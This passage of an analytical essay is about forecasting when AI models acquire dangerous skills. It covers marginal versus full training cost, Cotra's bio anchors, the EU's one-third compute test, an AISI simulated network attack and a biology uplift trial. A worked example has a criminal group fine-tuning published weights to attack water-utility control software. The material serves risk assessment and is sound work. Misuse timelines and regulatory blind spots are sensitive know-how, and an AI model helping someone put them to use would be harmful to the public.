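| Who can build the first model with the skill, and when? | Full charge (P + m) | How soon others can add the skill to an existing model |
| Once a pretrained model exists, how soon can a new skill follow, and who can add it? | Marginal cost (m) | Who has the pretrained model |
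| How widely will people use the skill? | Number of copies and running cost | Whether a model can learn the skill at all |
| When will a model learn a skill for which nobody has data? | None of them; find out who has access to practice | How much practice the model will need |

The table omits the amortized share because it doesn't give a date. A developer can use it to judge whether a corpus has repaid its cost, but nobody can train a ten-thousandth of a pretrained model and get one skill from it.

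How small m is depends partly on what the model had already learned from the corpus, as the experiments with withheld data showed. For the skills in the last row, such as negotiating with a militia (Reed's example), it makes more sense to ask which companies have models doing the work than how many tokens they own.

### How Cotra charged for training

The best-known forecast that counts all of a model's training is Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting Transformative AI from Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She defined transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times as fast. She told Filan (2021, *Forecasting Transformative AI*) that she estimated when a developer could afford to train one model that would have this effect if many copies of it were at work. She therefore counted the cost of training once, however many copies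 were used.

Cotra estimated the required computation in arithmetic operations instead of tokens. She told Filan that data and practice environments might still be missing when the computation became affordable, so her date could be too early. It could also be too late, because several specialised models might have the same effect sooner than one general model.

Her starting point was that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second. She assumed that a transformative model built with 2020 methods would need about ten times as many. The other ingredient is the amount of experience the model needs, which she measured in subjective seconds. One subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in a second, or three to four words for a reader. The cost of training is then

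operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per sample × number of samples

The middle term is the effective horizon length, which Cotra defined as the average amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or worse. A few words are enough if the model is predicting the next word, but if it is running a company, a year might pass before anyone could tell.

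Cotra didn't know which horizon length was right, or whether this was the right way to estimate the cost at all. She therefore spread her bets over six "anchors", which Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out:

| Anchor | What it is based on | Central estimate, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, samples of up to 1,000 subjective seconds | 10^32 | 15% |
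| Genome | As many weights as the genome has bytes, samples lasting years | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, samples of up to 12 days | 3×10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, samples of up to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are too low. Dividing 10^32 by the model's 10^16 operations per subjective second gives 10^16 seconds of experience, or about 300 million years. With a long horizon, the figure is about 30 trillion years. Cotra had already built the inefficiency of current methods into her forecast, so one can't object that she overlooked it.

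Pretraining complicates the choice of horizon. Suppose a model gets 10^16 seconds of experience from short samples and then practises on a million samples that each last a year. The long samples add 3×10^13 seconds, or 0.3%. The average horizon stays short even though the model has learned a long task, so a small amount of extra training could bring the whole forecast forward. The practice might still take a long time, because a thousand copies working at a person's pace would need a thousand years to finish it.

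*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) refines Cotra's assumption that the data needed is proportional to the horizon. In a simple artificial task, the data needed was a fixed amount plus an amount proportional to the horizon. If the fixed amount is 100 units and each step adds one, doubling the horizon from 50 steps to 100 raises the total by only a third, from 150 to 200. The experiment varied only the length of the task, whereas Cotra's horizon also includes noise and how rarely the model gets a reward.

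### What happened to the forecast

Cotra's calculation gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she summarised her view at the time of the calculation as a median of about 2050. That year she moved the median to 2040.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) blames most of the error on Cotra's estimate of how fast training would become more efficient. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She thought progress towards a transformative model would be slower and chose a halving time of two to three years. But the efficiency of training leading models improved about threefold a year. Together with growth in computing power, this made the effective computation for the largest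 training runs grow 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold that Cotra's figures implied.

By a rough calculation, correcting one growth rate moves the forecast date by a decade without changing the estimated amount of data. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in 2020, and the medium-horizon anchor is about 3×10^11 times higher. At 3.6-fold growth a year, developers would reach the anchor after about 21 years, in 2041. At 10.7-fold, they would reach it after about 11 years, in 2031.

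Alexander concludes that the method worked well apart from this input. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can settle this yet because the true requirement is unknown. The anchors range from 10^28 to 10^41, so a forecaster could defend almost any date this century by weighting them differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an alternative from Epoch AI, the Direct Approach, which uses scaling laws to set an upper limit on the computation without reference to the brain.

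The threefold yearly gain measures how much less computation a developer needs for the same result, which is different from a gain in sample efficiency. Some of the saving may come from better-chosen data. Forethought says it is unclear how much less data language models now need when they train from scratch.

A second confusion concerns the word "horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the research organisation METR, introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. Cotra's horizon is the amount of data needed to judge a change during training, so a model could train on short samples and still succeed at long tasks. Alexander argues that Cotra's shortest horizon is ruled out because models already do tasks that take people seconds and AGI hasn't arrived. That doesn't follow under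 her definition, because the short-horizon anchor is an estimate of how much training is enough, and it can't be ruled out this way until developers have done that much.

Recent forecasts also tie progress to computation. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that METR's time horizon and training computation both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, the research that improves algorithms also requires computation, so if computation grows more slowly, the time horizon's growth slows in proportion. Using OpenAI's projection of its computing power, they find that models would manage month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. This method is useful for judging when the leading models will gain a general ability, but not how quickly someone could add a particular skill to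 an existing model.

### The European Union's one-third test

Regulators also have to choose a count. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 operations for models in the highest risk class and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

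The test compares the computation used for adaptation with that used for pretraining, and the training runs described earlier fall far below the threshold of a third. For the same model, training on a token takes roughly as much computation in fine-tuning as in pretraining, so shares of tokens are a fair guide to shares of computation. The filtered biology models resisted further training on text equal to 0.055% of their pretraining data, and a company could do 600 times that much training without reaching a third. The support-desk practice came to about 0.01% of a typical corpus.

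The Commission designed the test to decide who has legal duties, and the original developer keeps its duties when somebody else modifies the model. It makes sense not to treat every small company that fine-tunes a chatbot as a model developer. But the test would miss almost every case in which someone adds a skill with little extra training if it were used to warn of dangerous competence.

It would also miss the system Byrnes expects. Google used about 2.5×10^24 operations to train its PaLM model in 2022. A thousandth of that is 2.5×10^21, which is a fortieth of the lower threshold.

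### A simulated attack and a biology laboratory

In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. It was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

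This is strong evidence against the broadest form of the sceptic's conclusion, since current methods did produce a model that can carry out a long sequence of attack steps. But it provides very little evidence about data efficiency, because AISI tested a finished model and outsiders don't know how many tokens of programming or security practice went into it. The skill could have come mostly from a larger P or a larger m. To find out, someone would have to give an older pretrained model the same practice and compare the two.

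The result is more informative about how many tokens the model uses when it runs. At three successes in ten attempts, each success took up to about 330 million tokens, more than the language a person takes in by adulthood. A better model might need far fewer, and the same model might do worse with a smaller token budget. The simulated network had no defenders who could respond, so the test didn't cover learning during a contest, the case in which the sceptic's argument is hardest to answer.

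The biology evidence comes from a randomized trial that the research group Active Site ran between June and August 2025. The group gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. Half could use language models and the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. About 5.2% of those with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not significant.

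Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate effect on completing the whole sequence. Across the separate tasks, the researchers estimated that novices with a model were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the model may have slightly reduced their chances or more than doubled them.

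This trial measured whether a model's knowledge helped human novices acquire a practical skill in a few weeks. The result depends on the novices' dexterity, patience and questions as well as on the model. The trial doesn't estimate P or m for any model. It also used models from mid-2025, so it can't establish how much models from late 2026 would help a novice.

The results of AISI's test and the trial could therefore both be correct. A network attack takes place entirely in software that the model can operate, while laboratory work needs someone to carry out the instructions. A forecast of dangerous competence should specify whether the model has to act alone or help a person, because practice data for one may be of little use for the other.

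### One invented skill, several dates

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model in January 2027, having trained it on 20 trillion tokens for $500 million. The model fails every test of a dangerous skill, taking over a water company's control software. A criminal group has $5 million to spend. These figures are invented, but the prices for practice tasks and tokens are the ones used earlier.

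A forecaster who uses the full charge assumes that the group has to pay for P + m. The group has a hundredth of the money it would need. If the cost of training an equally good model falls threefold a year, it falls a hundredfold in log 100 / log 3 = 4.2 years, so the group could afford the model in March 2031.

A forecaster who uses the marginal cost starts from the published weights. The group needs 1,000 practice tasks at $2,000 each. Twenty engineers who each write one task a week would finish in 50 weeks, and training would take another two. The model would have the skill in January 2028, for about $2 million plus a small amount for computation. If a data company already sells suitable tasks, the group could buy them and have the skill in mid-January 2027.

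A forecast of wide use requires the running cost. Suppose that in January 2028 an attempt takes 50 million tokens at $15 per million, which comes to $750. Suppose also that ordinary criminals will use the skill once an attempt costs $30. If the price falls fivefold a year, it will reach that level in January 2030.

| Count | Event | Date | Warning time | What an observer could notice first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
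| Full charge | The group trains its own model | March 2031 | 4.2 years | A very large training run |
| Marginal cost, no tasks yet | The group adds the skill | January 2028 | 1 year | People writing practice tasks |
| Marginal cost, tasks on sale | The group adds the skill | Mid-January 2027 | 2 weeks | A purchase |
| Running cost | Ordinary criminals use the skill | January 2030 | 3 years | A falling price per attempt |

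Because the weights are public, counting only the examples added afterwards gives the right date for the first attack. Counting the whole pretraining corpus gives a date more than three years too late, because it assumes the group must train a model that it can download. If the developer had kept the weights private, the group would have to steal them, get the developer to fine-tune the model for it, or wait until it could afford to train its own. Publishing the weights changed the date far more than any plausible error in P would have.

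The warning time also depends on what the forecaster watches. If nobody outside the group fine-tunes the model, its score stays at zero throughout 2027. A safety team could learn more by writing 50 of the tasks itself, training a copy of the model on them and measuring how fast the score rises.

None of these dates holds if the skill depends on how the water company's staff respond. The group would then need to practise against people who react, which adding more tokens to P wouldn't provide, so a forecaster would have to find out who has access to real control rooms or convincing replicas.

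### Common mistakes

Most errors in such forecasts leave a visible sign.

| Mistake | Sign that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Comparing a model's whole training with a person's practice | The model's figure starts from random weights, and the person's starts from the first lesson |
| Billing the whole corpus to every skill | The totals for all the skills add up to more data than anyone used |
| Assuming that anyone can add a skill cheaply | The forecast doesn't specify who has the model's weights |
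| Treating a low score as a long delay | Nobody fine-tuned the model before testing it |
| Counting practice tasks but not attempts | The figure would stay the same if the model made 1,000 attempts per task instead of 16 |
| Treating cheaper training as better sample efficiency | The evidence gives prices or operations, but no amounts of data |
| Mixing up the two kinds of horizon | The forecast uses the length of a task as if it were the data needed per training sample |
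| Concluding that danger is distant because a method is missing | The forecast has no estimate of how long the search or the scaling up would take |
| Treating "no significant gain" as "no gain" | The forecast leaves out the range of effects that the data allow |
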